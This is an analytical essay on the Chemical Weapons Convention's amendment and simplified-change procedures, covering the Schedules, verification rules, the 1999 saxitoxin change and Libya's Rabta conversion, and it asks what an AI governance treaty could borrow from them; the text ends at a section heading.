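# How the Chemical Weapons Convention Changes Its Annexes, and Whether an AI Treaty Could Update Its Verification Rules the Same Way

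## The Convention, its annexes and the bodies that run it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. States signed it in Paris in January 1993, it came into force on 29 April 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it.

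The drafters put most of the Convention's technical detail into annexes and gave states a quick way to change it. Under Article XV, an administrative or technical change to an annex takes effect without ratification if the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends it and no party to the treaty objects within 90 days. The OPCW's consolidated text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, records three sets of changes made under Article XV, from 1999, 2005 and 2020. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need a similar procedure, and probably more urgently, because the methods for checking what AI developers do are new and still changing. Whether it could borrow the Convention's procedure depends on what the annexes do and who decides on changes to them.

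### What the Convention bans

Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Members must also destroy their stocks and close their chemical weapons factories. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Since then, inspectors have worked mostly in the civilian chemical industry.

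Article II defines a chemical weapon broadly. Any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical used to make a toxic one) counts unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to deliver such chemicals also count. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

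Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. *What is a CW*, an online explainer from The Trench, says the Convention prohibits purposes rather than the chemicals themselves so that it covers future toxic chemicals as well as known ones. The clause about types and quantities is important in practice because inspectors cannot observe intent directly. They can see, for example, that a medical laboratory has far more nerve agent than its research could explain.

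Chlorine is the clearest example. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and industry now uses it in many ordinary products. No Schedule lists it, yet anyone who releases it to hurt people is using a chemical weapon. In January 2026 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 named people and affected dozens more, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

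A single substance can also be lawful in one setting and banned in another. Police may use the tear gas CS to control riots at home, but the Convention forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare. In 2024 Ukraine gave the OPCW samples from an incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region, and the OPCW reports that two laboratories found CS in them. The laboratory results alone cannot establish who released it or why.

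### The Annex on Chemicals

The ban extends to any toxic chemical, but no organisation could watch every use of every poison. The Annex on Chemicals therefore lists the substances that members must declare and open to inspection, sorted into three Schedules. The drafters specified that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so the ban already covered the Novichok nerve agents before they were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020.

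For each Schedule the Annex gives criteria that states must take into account, without any formula for weighing them.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, and for others that pose a high risk. A chemical can pose a high risk because its structure is close to that of a listed chemical, because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or because it is the precursor in the last step of making a Schedule 1 agent. Chemicals in either group should also have little or no peaceful use. Sarin, mustard gas and ricin are all listed. Several entries define a family of chemicals by structure, so the entry that gives sarin and soman as examples also covers every other combination of the chemical groups it specifies.

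Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities and that pose a "significant" risk, either because they are toxic enough themselves or because they are important in making other listed agents. One example is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers former weapons and useful precursors that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A chemical with a large civilian market therefore tends to be placed in a Schedule with lighter controls, even if armies have used it to kill, as they did phosgene.

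### The Verification Annex

The Verification Annex has eleven Parts and is about a hundred pages long. After definitions and general rules for inspectors, it covers the destruction of weapons and of the factories that made them (mainly Parts IV and V), the civilian chemical industry (Parts VI to IX), challenge inspections (Part X) and investigations of alleged use (Part XI). A separate Confidentiality Annex protects what inspectors learn.

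Every year, each member declares the industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and large plants that make other organic chemicals. The set amount differs by Schedule. Inspectors then visit some of these sites, and the last column below gives the number of inspections OPCW counted in 2024.

| Chemicals | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Inspections in 2024 |
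|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g; any amount if for protective purposes | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes per plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 |

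The Convention limits how much these visits can burden a company. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, they give 120 hours' notice and stay for up to 24 hours, unless the host agrees to more. Each year, a country can receive no more than three inspections at these last two types of site combined, plus 5 per cent of the number it has declared, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 such sites would get eight at most.

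More than two thirds of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024 went to plants whose products are on no Schedule. Even at these plants, inspectors particularly aim to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, and any sampling checks for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A new nerve agent outside the Schedules would be just as illegal as sarin, but no industrial declaration would have to name it and inspectors would not look for it in routine sampling.

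Any member may ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory over a suspected breach, regardless of lists or declarations. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry and cannot refuse the inspection. It may negotiate over how much the team sees, which the Convention calls managed access, but it must provide access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. According to the OPCW, no member requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

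### The bodies and how they vote

The Conference of the States Parties is the OPCW's highest body. Every member has a seat and one vote, and it normally meets once a year. It adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General and oversees how members carry out the treaty. About every five years it also holds a special session to review the Convention's operation in light of new science. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking consensus. If there is still none, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting decides.

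The Executive Council runs the organisation between Conferences. Its members serve two-year terms, and seats are divided by region: nine each for Africa and Asia, ten for Western European and other states, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The Council supervises the staff, considers doubts about compliance and makes recommendations to member states.

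The Council also has a stricter voting rule than the Conference. A decision of substance needs two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes. A member that abstains or stays away therefore makes a decision harder to reach, whereas an abstention in the Conference is not counted.

States compete for these seats. Russia lost its place in 2023, one vote short of the 66 it needed, and failed again in November 2026 with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) by the Russian state news agency TASS. A state outside the Council cannot vote on its recommendations, but it can still object afterwards under Article XV, as can every party to the Convention.

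The Director-General heads the permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, for a four-year term that the Conference can renew once. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior took over in July 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The Secretariat, which includes the inspectors, receives declarations, carries out inspections and must tell the Council about any doubt over compliance that it cannot settle with the state concerned. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and neither they nor the Director-General has a vote.

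The Scientific Advisory Board does not vote either. The Director-General appoints its members for their expertise, in consultation with the member states, and they serve as individuals, not as national delegates. The Board advises on developments in science and technology relevant to the Convention. The Director-General can also set up temporary groups of experts on specific questions.

### Ratification and silence

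A treaty usually comes to bind a state in two steps. Negotiators first adopt a text. Each government then completes the steps its constitution requires, often including a vote in parliament, and deposits a formal document of ratification. The Convention could take effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification, and more than four years passed between its signing and its entry into force. The *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide*, which the World Federation of United Nations Associations produced for students, notes that Israel has signed but not ratified the Convention, so Israel is not a member.

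If the same two steps apply to later changes, a government that does nothing is not bound by them. Under a silence rule, by contrast, the organisation circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the change binds every state unless one objects by then. The members have still consented, since each accepted the rule when it ratified the treaty, but they did so before they knew what the changes would be.

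The silence rule is faster than ratification because only a state that objects to a change has to act. Ratification by 193 members would require many parliaments to find time for matters as small as the paperwork for a shipment of toxin. But a parliament may never see a change that binds its country, and a small foreign ministry may miss the deadline to object. The Convention's drafters reduced these risks by limiting the rule to administrative or technical changes to the annexes.

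A silence rule also has to specify what happens when a state objects. An objection could block the proposal, exempt only the objecting state, or send the question to a vote. The Convention uses the third option, and the Conference decides.

### Requirements and verification rules

A requirement is what a treaty obliges states to do or not to do. A verification rule governs how anyone checks that they comply.

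The Convention allows a member to hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Under the verification rules, the member must declare each year what its small production facility made, used and stored, and must admit inspectors. The inspectors also check that no reaction vessel there is larger than 100 litres. This limit makes their job easier because equipment that small restricts what the facility could make, whatever its records show.

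The annexes contain some of the Convention's requirements as well as verification rules. The Verification Annex sets the 1-tonne limit a few pages before the declaration rules that help to check it. The Schedules affect both kinds of rule. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 makes it subject to declaration and inspection, and also brings it under the 1-tonne limit and a ban on transfers to non-members. A change to a technical list can therefore further restrict what states may do.

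For an AI example, suppose states agree that nobody may train a model above a certain compute threshold without an international review. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations performed during training. To verify this requirement, a rule might oblige data centre operators to declare their specialised chips, and let inspectors estimate each site's training computation from the number of chips and their running time. If a developer learns to spread one training run across several sites, inspectors who count site by site could pass a run that breaks the limit. States would then have to rewrite the verification rule, but they could leave the limit unchanged.

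## The two routes for changing the Convention, as written in 1993

Article XV gives states two ways to revise the Convention, and any member state may propose either one. An amendment can alter any part of the treaty but needs ratification. The simplified procedure does not need ratification, but it can alter only the annexes. Paragraph 4 reserves some parts of the annexes for amendment, so the proposing state cannot always use the simplified procedure.

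### Amendments

A state that wants an amendment sends its text to the Director-General, who circulates it to all members and to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's formal custodian. If at least one third of the members (65 of today's 193) write back within 30 days to support considering the proposal, the members hold an Amendment Conference, the only meeting that may take it up. This meeting directly follows a regular session of the Conference unless the states that asked for it want an earlier date, and it must take place at least 60 days after the text was circulated.

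To adopt the amendment, a majority of all members (97 at present) must vote for it and no state may vote against it. Every state that voted yes must then ratify. The amendment enters into force for all members 30 days after the last of those states deposits its ratification.

Suppose 120 states vote for an amendment and the other 73 abstain or stay away. If only 119 of the 120 ratify, the amendment binds no state. Once the last one ratifies, it binds all 193 members, including the 73 that neither voted for it nor ratified it. A state can therefore block an amendment by voting no, or by voting yes and then failing to ratify, which the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* calls a "double veto opportunity". The second veto may be unintentional, because ratification has no deadline and a bill that never reaches the top of a parliament's agenda has the same effect as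 a refusal.

Under this rule, a supporter with a slow parliament may also help more by abstaining, because each yes vote beyond the 97th adds one more ratification that the amendment needs before it can enter into force.

In *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the legal scholar Andrea de Guttry (1991) pointed out that an early draft gave every state a veto, which made the main text virtually impossible to amend. He compared it with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and lets two thirds of the states present and voting adopt an amendment. The final Convention kept the veto, and its members have never amended it. All three sets of changes so far went through the simplified procedure.

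### The simplified procedure, step by step

The simplified procedure, set out in paragraph 5(a) to (g), replaces ratification with a series of deadlines. The table shows the latest day for each step, counted from the day the Director-General receives the proposal, if everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody objects.

| Latest day | Who acts | Step | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member state | Sends the proposal and supporting information to the Director-General, who promptly forwards them to all members, the Council and the UN Secretary-General | (a) |
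| 60 | Director-General | Sends members and the Council an evaluation of the proposal's consequences | (b) |
| 90 | Executive Council | Recommends adoption or rejection, with an explanation | (c) |
| 100 | All member states | Acknowledge receipt of the recommendation | (c) |
| 180 | Any member state | Last day to object | (d) |
| About 180 | Director-General | Notifies members of the approval | (f) |
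| About 360 | | The change enters into force for all members | (g) |

The evaluation and the Council's examination overlap, so if the Director-General takes the full 60 days, the Council has only a month left to study the evaluation and agree on a recommendation. The evaluation must cover all possible consequences for the Convention and its implementation, but the Director-General does not approve or reject the proposed change. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has an almost identical step. According to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, that treaty's evaluation is limited to the change's impact and involves no formal recommendation.

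The Council needs 28 of its 41 votes to make a recommendation, so 14 members can block one. Paragraph 5 requires the Council to make a recommendation within 90 days but has no rule for a deadlock. Both the objection period and the referral to the Conference depend on a recommendation, so it is unclear how a proposal would move forward without one.

A state has 90 days to object from the day it receives the recommendation, which is presumably why it must acknowledge receipt within 10 days. It does not have to give reasons.

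The final 180 days are a default. The Council can recommend another period, or the Conference can set one if the proposal reaches it. The Director-General and the Council can also finish before their deadlines. The 90-day objection period is the only long stage that nobody can shorten. If the Council made its recommendation on day 30 and proposed that the change take effect 30 days after approval, the change would be in force on about day 150.

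### What an objection does

If a state objects, the proposal is no longer adopted automatically and goes to the next session of the Conference "as a matter of substance". The Conference's ordinary voting rule then applies, so if consensus fails, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. If 150 states vote yes or no, opponents need 51 votes to defeat the change, whereas a single no vote defeats an amendment.

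The objecting state does gain time, because the Conference normally meets once a year. An objection on day 180 could delay a decision until about day 545. Approved changes take effect 180 days later by default, so the change would take effect almost two years after the proposal. A special session could shorten the wait. It would seem to count, because paragraph 5 refers to the Conference's "next session", while the rule on Amendment Conferences mentions a "regular session".

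The same rules apply when the Council recommends rejection. The proposal fails unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the Conference decides. The state that made the proposal can itself object, so it can always get a vote once the Council has made its recommendation. Two thirds of the Conference can then adopt a change that the Council opposed.

A change that the Conference adopts also binds the states that voted against it. De Guttry noted that this departs from the classical principle that a treaty can change only with the consent of all its parties. He thought the right to withdraw partly made up for this. Under Article XVI, a state may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. A change takes effect after 180 days by default, so a state that lost the vote could leave before the change applied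 to it.

### Which provisions qualify

States can change the 24 articles of the Convention only by amendment. For the three annexes the rules differ.

Every change to the Annex on Chemicals must go through the simplified procedure, and nobody has to show that the change is technical. This applies to the criteria for each Schedule as well as to the list of chemicals, so states could rewrite the criteria for Schedule 1 by the same procedure they use to add a nerve agent to that Schedule.

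A change to the Verification Annex can go through the simplified procedure only if it relates "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". Paragraph 4 excludes from this procedure Part X, on challenge inspections, and the definitions in Part I that relate exclusively to those inspections. If the definitions were not excluded, a state could try to widen or narrow challenge inspections by redefining a term. Paragraph 4 also excludes two sections of the Confidentiality Annex, which cover the general principles for handling secret information and the protection of sensitive sites during inspections.

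The Convention does not define "administrative or technical". The *Analysis* paraphrases it as "minor changes", but paragraph 4 sets no limit on size, and a technical change can have large effects. Suppose a state proposed cutting the notice for inspections at Schedule 3 plants from 120 hours to 48. A supporter could call this technical because it changes a number and not the purpose of the inspection, but a company that had to receive inspectors at two days' notice might disagree. The 1-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is a harder case, because it is a requirement even though it appears in the Verification Annex. The word "only" favours the stricter reading, under which a proposal that mixes technical adjustments with new obligations would not qualify.

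Member states themselves settle disputes over whether a change is technical. The Council must consider this question before it makes a recommendation. In the test ban treaty's version of the procedure, according to FAS, a state can object because it thinks a change is either not technical or a bad idea. Under the Convention's paragraph 5, the Conference also decides both questions, so two thirds of the states voting can decide that a disputed change is technical and adopt it.

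A state that disagrees with that decision has little recourse. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that a dispute between members can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent. The Council or the Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

### Changing what inspectors check and how they check it

Article XV makes it easier to change which chemicals inspectors look for than to change how they look for them. Both kinds of change follow the same timetable, but opponents of a new entry in the Schedules can argue only about the chemical, while opponents of a new inspection rule can argue both that it is unwise and that it is not technical.

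The gap is much wider for challenge inspections, which can reach undeclared sites but have the rules that are hardest to update. An inspected state has 108 hours to let inspectors inside the perimeter. If experience showed that this was long enough to hide evidence, states could shorten the period only by amendment, which a single vote against would block.

Changing the list can also change how strictly inspectors check. An asterisk next to BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2, lowers the amount a plant may handle without a declaration to 1 kg a year, compared with 100 kg for other toxic chemicals on that Schedule. The thresholds are in the Verification Annex, but the asterisk is in the Annex on Chemicals. States could therefore add an asterisk to another of those chemicals, cutting its threshold from 100 kg to 1 kg, without meeting the "administrative or technical" test.

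Negotiation as well as science shaped the Schedules. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in which the chairman of the negotiating committee explained his draft, records that years of hard bargaining over the Schedules ended without full consensus. Some delegations wanted botulinum toxin on Schedule 2 because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, but the prevailing view was that the two toxins already on Schedule 1 were enough.

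Delegations also disagreed about the precursors of two nitrogen mustards. Some wanted to delete them from Schedule 3, and others wanted to move them up to Schedule 2. The chairman kept them in Schedule 3 and asked states to weigh that compromise together with another part of the package, which exempted many users of Schedule 3 chemicals from declarations. Negotiators had thus traded the contents of the schedules against the verification rules.

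In the data centre example from the previous section, if an AI treaty put its compute threshold in an annex like the Annex on Chemicals, states could lower the threshold without arguing over whether the change was technical. A new rule telling inspectors to add up computation across several sites would first have to qualify as technical. If the treaty also followed the Convention on challenge inspections, changing the rules for entering undeclared data centres would require an amendment. An AI treaty would probably have to revise its methods more often than its limits, so if it copied paragraph 4 unchanged, its most common revisions would be easier to dispute than changes to its limits.

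### Why the negotiators chose this design

The clause changed a good deal during the last year of negotiations. De Guttry worked from the August 1991 draft, in which the simplified procedure covered only the Schedules and the criteria for them. Negotiators had left blank the number of objections that would stop a change from taking effect automatically. An approved change would have entered into force after 60 days. It was also doubtful whether an individual state could propose a change, though de Guttry thought it should be able to.

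The next summary draft, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, already had the main features of the final version. The simplified procedure now covered most of the Verification Annex and parts of the Confidentiality Annex. One objection would send a proposal to the Conference, and the wait before entry into force had grown to 180 days. The Conference on Disarmament draft of 10 August made only small changes, such as requiring the Director-General to notify the UN Secretary-General as well as the members.

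According to the chairman's note, delegations did not want a "split regime", in which different members of a security treaty follow different rules, so any revision had to take effect for everyone at once. Several states also insisted that their parliaments ratify amendments, because the Convention required national laws and affected rights that their constitutions protected. Requiring every member to ratify would have satisfied both groups, but the chairman thought it would have made the Convention "unamendable".

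The negotiators required ratification only from the states that vote for an amendment. A parliament that wants a say can get one by making sure its government attends the Amendment Conference and votes. The negotiators accepted the veto to win agreement from states that wanted to make certain articles impossible to amend.

Delegations disagreed most sharply over which provisions could change without ratification. A great majority wanted the simplified procedure to cover all the annexes. They argued that nobody had tested the annexes' detailed verification procedures enough in practice, and that waiting for parliaments would keep states from adapting the procedures as they gained experience. A smaller group wanted to keep ratification for most of the annexes, because a new inspection rule could require new national laws or affect civil rights.

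The negotiators compromised. They extended the simplified procedure to most of the annexes, as the majority wanted, but limited it to administrative or technical changes and excluded the provisions that most affected civil rights. They could have had a second reason for caution about challenge inspections. The Conference on Disarmament note describes the rules for these inspections as a balance between assurance that states are complying, the sovereignty of the inspected state and the prevention of abuse. The chairman listed them among the subjects on which the delegations had not reached full consensus.

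In 1991, de Guttry defended the simplified procedure as a way to keep up with chemistry, which he expected to continue producing new substances that the rules did not cover. The majority in 1992 was more worried about the inspection methods, which it expected to need correction once inspectors had used them. The majority's concern is closer to the position of AI negotiators today, and it is also the one on which the majority had to make concessions.

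### The 1996 test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has nearly the same procedure. The FAS analysis describes the same deadlines and the same fallback to a two-thirds vote in the Conference after an objection.

The first difference is that calling an Amendment Conference takes a majority of the members instead of one third, so amendments are harder to start. The second is that no annex works like the Annex on Chemicals, where every change automatically qualifies for the simpler route. Even a revision of the list of monitoring stations has to be administrative or technical to use that route.

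The simplified procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers the rules for its monitoring network and data centre, the list of stations, and the parameters for screening the events that the stations record. The rules for on-site inspections still require an amendment, as do those for challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test-ban treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion, so states have no list of banned devices to update, and the simplified procedure serves mainly to update the methods of detection. Negotiators can therefore write a simplified procedure for verification rules even when the treaty's basic requirement stays fixed.

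The test ban treaty has not entered into force, however, so its version of the procedure is untested. The Biological Weapons Convention provides no further example. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added verification to it, but the talks collapsed in 2001 and states never adopted a text.

### What the US Senate required

The US Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the Convention came into force, and attached 28 conditions, two of which deal directly with Article XV (U.S. Senate, 1997).

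Condition 6 requires a US representative to attend every Amendment Conference and to vote yes or no on every proposal rather than abstain. It also requires the President to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate. The negotiating chairman had suggested this safeguard to parliaments five years earlier. If the United States votes no, the amendment fails. If it votes yes, the amendment cannot take effect for any member until two thirds of the senators present agree to it. With all 100 senators voting, 34 could block an amendment for all 193 members.

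The Senate has much less power over additions to the Schedules. Under Condition 23, the President must notify the Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations within 10 days after the Director-General tells member states of a proposed addition. The President must then send a report within 60 days, or within 30 days of a positive recommendation from the Council if that comes sooner. The report must assess the likely effects on US industry, the costs and benefits for national security and the consequences for US obligations under the Verification Annex. Before the Council acts, the President must also consult the Senate on whether the United States should object.

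These dates fit awkwardly with Article XV. The Director-General's evaluation may not arrive until day 60, so the President could have to send the Senate a report without having seen it. The consultation also comes before there is any recommendation to object to. This early timing does let the Senate influence how the United States votes in the Council, if it has a seat there, as well as whether the country objects afterwards. The Senate does not get a vote on the addition, and a US objection would only send the question to the Conference.

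President Clinton welcomed the Senate's vote of 74 to 26 and promised to implement its conditions, while reserving his constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy and carry out treaties (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997).

Other conditions reflect the civil rights concerns that had divided the negotiators in 1992. If the owner of an American site refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The U.S. Senate also required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States under the Convention would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A verification rule that relied on sending samples abroad would conflict with that condition, even if every other member considered the rule purely technical.

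Condition 23 applies only to additions to the Schedules. The Senate did not ask for the same notice and impact report for proposed changes to the Verification Annex, although such changes could alter what foreign inspectors do inside American plants.

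## The first changes: toxin shipments and converted factories, 1997–2005

The members first used the simplified procedure to change the Verification Annex. In 1999 they let laboratories receive tiny amounts of a toxin without 30 days' notice, and in 2005 they let states that joined late convert old weapons factories to peaceful use. Each change added one paragraph, and the two are numbered 5 bis and 72 bis so that later paragraphs keep their numbers.

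### Shellfish tests and the 30-day rule

Saxitoxin is a poison that certain marine plankton produce during "red tides". Shellfish filter the water, store the toxin and pass it on to anyone who eats them. The illness, paralytic shellfish poisoning, can kill, and doctors in the late 1990s had no antidote. Nobody could predict when a red tide would come or how long the shellfish would stay poisonous afterwards, so more than 30 countries tested their catch.

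Saxitoxin is also one of the two toxins on Schedule 1, along with ricin. The only shellfish test that regulators accepted internationally used mice, and laboratories had to calibrate it with pure saxitoxin. Any country that wanted to certify its shellfish therefore needed very small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical. One supplier shipped it in units of 360 micrograms.

Under Part VI of the Verification Annex, the sending and receiving states must each notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before transferring any Schedule 1 chemical. The rule set no minimum quantity, so the same wait applied to a vial of saxitoxin for a fisheries laboratory and a shipment of nerve agent. Before the Convention, laboratories could get supplies within days. Afterwards, delivery could take up to six or eight weeks, according to OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). Paperwork in the two countries presumably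 accounted for some of the time beyond the 30-day notice period.

The seminar took place on 23 and 24 September 1998. The Secretariat invited ten scientists from six member states, and eight of them presented papers. Another 37 government experts and scientists came from 22 states, and members of the Scientific Advisory Board attended part of it. The organisers wanted technical information for the Executive Council, which already had the problem on its agenda. They kept specific proposals and legal questions out of the discussion.

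Thirteen participants signed a statement saying that the 30-day notice put lives at risk and that researchers urgently needed saxitoxin labelled with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the toxin easy to trace. They said transfers of less than 5 milligrams (about 14 of the 360-microgram units) could meet the urgent needs of research and public health.

Many of the signatories worked with saxitoxin, and one of the papers came from Jellett Biotek, which sold test kits, so they were not neutral. The published summary contains no example of a poisoning that followed a late delivery, but the argument does not depend on one. A red tide can arrive without warning, and a laboratory that runs out of its calibration standard cannot wait six weeks to find out whether the local mussels are safe. The scientists also expected new tests to take years to validate and to need some saxitoxin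 anyway, so the problem could not be left to better technology.

### Paragraph 5 bis

On 9 October 1998, 15 days after the seminar ended and before the Convention had been changed, the Council adopted an "interim practical guideline" on saxitoxin transfers for medical and diagnostic purposes, to last 270 days. The guideline was presumably meant to let urgent shipments go ahead on shorter notice.

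Canada proposed the permanent change, and the Executive Council recommended adopting it on 15 January 1999, at a meeting called outside its regular sessions. OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999) gives no date for the proposal, but if the Council kept to its 90-day limit, Canada submitted it no earlier than 17 October 1998.

Under paragraph 5 bis, states that transfer 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes can notify the Secretariat as late as the time of the transfer, instead of 30 days before it. The exception covers no other chemical or use. Saxitoxin is also valuable in basic research because it blocks the sodium channels in nerve cells, but a laboratory that wants it only for research must still wait 30 days.

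No state objected, and the change took effect on 31 October 1999, 30 months after the Convention itself. The Council kept the default wait of 180 days, so the notice of approval would have gone out on about 4 May. The German government later wrote that the 180 days ran from a notification by the UN, the treaty's custodian, but the notification that OPCW cites in the official text is dated 8 October 1999, only 23 days before the change took effect. The Director-General's notice must therefore have started the 180 days, as Article XV provides.

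The long wait probably did laboratories little harm. The interim guideline would have lapsed in early July, so the Council extended it on 29 April 1999. The Council had introduced the practice within about two weeks, but the Convention's text did not reflect it until more than a year later.

A correction to the new paragraph took effect on 9 March 2000. Bundesregierung's *Verordnung zu einer verwaltungsmäßigen Modifikation des Chemiewaffenübereinkommens* (2003) called the correction editorial but did not identify the incorrect words. The Convention has six equally authentic language versions, so even a two-sentence paragraph can contain errors. In the corrected text that Germany printed, the English version requires notification "by the time of transfer", while the French version requires it before the transfer. Countries updated their national laws at different speeds. According to OPCW's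 *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), Finland timed its amendment for the day the change took effect, but the German government did not send its regulation to the upper house until April 2003.

### The proposal that failed

On 13 November 1998 Canada and the United Kingdom submitted another proposal, on retransfers of saxitoxin. Under Part VI, a state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to a third state. This ban probably explains why the seminar heard so much about tritium. If one country purifies the toxin and a second adds the tritium, sending the product to a laboratory in a third country is a retransfer. By September 1998 supplies of the labelled toxin had stopped for every state that could not purify saxitoxin itself, and some research programmes, including work on antidotes, had stopped completely.

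The proposal went through the early steps on schedule. The Director-General sent it to all members on 24 November, and his report is dated 11 January 1999, one day before his 60-day deadline. The Council considered the proposal at its session of 2 to 5 February but could not reach a consensus. Canada and the United Kingdom withdrew it about a week before the Council's 90-day deadline.

The OPCW did not record who opposed the proposal or why. A likely reason is that the retransfer ban keeps a Schedule 1 chemical from passing through a chain of countries, and an exception for research would have weakened it slightly. Paragraph 5 bis, by contrast, only changed the date by which two governments had to report a shipment that was already lawful.

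The Council could have voted on the proposal, and even after a rejection the sponsors could have taken it to the Conference. They withdrew it instead, which suggests that the Council's preference for consensus gave a few doubtful members more power than the voting rules did.

### Libya's factory at Rabta

In exceptional cases of compelling need, the Conference can let a state convert a chemical weapons factory to peaceful use instead of destroying it. The Verification Annex originally required states to complete all conversions within six years of the Convention's entry into force, by 29 April 2003. It had no provision for a state that joined later and had a factory worth converting.

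The Convention entered into force for Libya on 5 February 2004, nine months after the conversion deadline. Libya had declared a weapons factory at Rabta and wanted to use it to make low-cost AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis medicines for Africa. The existing rules would have required Libya to raze the buildings and destroy all the equipment, according to TribLive's *U.S. backs Libya on WMD law change* (2004).

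The United States, the United Kingdom and Italy helped Libya draft a change. US diplomatic cables, which the New Zealand news site Scoop republished, give a detailed account of the talks. The diplomats who wrote them were campaigning for the change, so their opinions of its critics deserve some caution.

In June 2004, the US delegation reported that France accepted the simplified procedure but disliked the text, which let the OPCW set each state's deadline case by case (*Status of Discussions on Libyan Extension Request and Rabta Conversion*, Scoop, 2004). France wanted one rule for everyone and suggested moving the deadline to 2009, twelve years after the Convention entered into force. The Americans replied that this would give Libya more time than it needed, while a country that joined in 2008 would have only a year.

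Germany accepted the text but doubted the procedure. It considered the conversion deadline a matter of substance, which would take it outside the simplified procedure, and preferred a Council decision. Russia was struggling to destroy its chemical weapons on time, and Germany feared that if members could reset a conversion deadline as a technical change, Russia might ask them to do the same for destruction deadlines. The US delegation cited the same risk in favor of the simplified procedure. It said a Council decision would make such changes look trivial and give Russia an even easier model to copy.

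The sponsors met part of France's objection before submitting their proposal. Several other governments, including Spain, Switzerland and Canada, also wanted a firm time limit. The four delegations discussed adding one during the Council session of 29 June to 2 July, according to the US delegation's report, *EC-37 Discussions of Technical Change to Permit Conversion* (Scoop, 2004). Under the final text, the Council sets a deadline for a late-joining state to ask to convert a factory, and the Conference sets the earliest practicable date for finishing the work. The conversion must be finished within six years of the Convention entering into force for that state, which for Libya meant by February 2010.

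Libya formally submitted the proposal on 16 July 2004 with twelve co-sponsors: the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, Yemen and eight African states. Five days later the OPCW's legal adviser, Santiago Oñate, told a US diplomat that he was preparing a paper to show that the change was technical. According to Scoop's *Rabta Conversion* (2004), the Secretariat had already taken that position and his job was to make the legal case for it. The Americans expected his paper to reassure delegations that had no lawyers to spare. The Secretariat has no vote, but because the meaning of "technical" is so vague, its opinion can settle the matter for many member states.

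### The Council's decision

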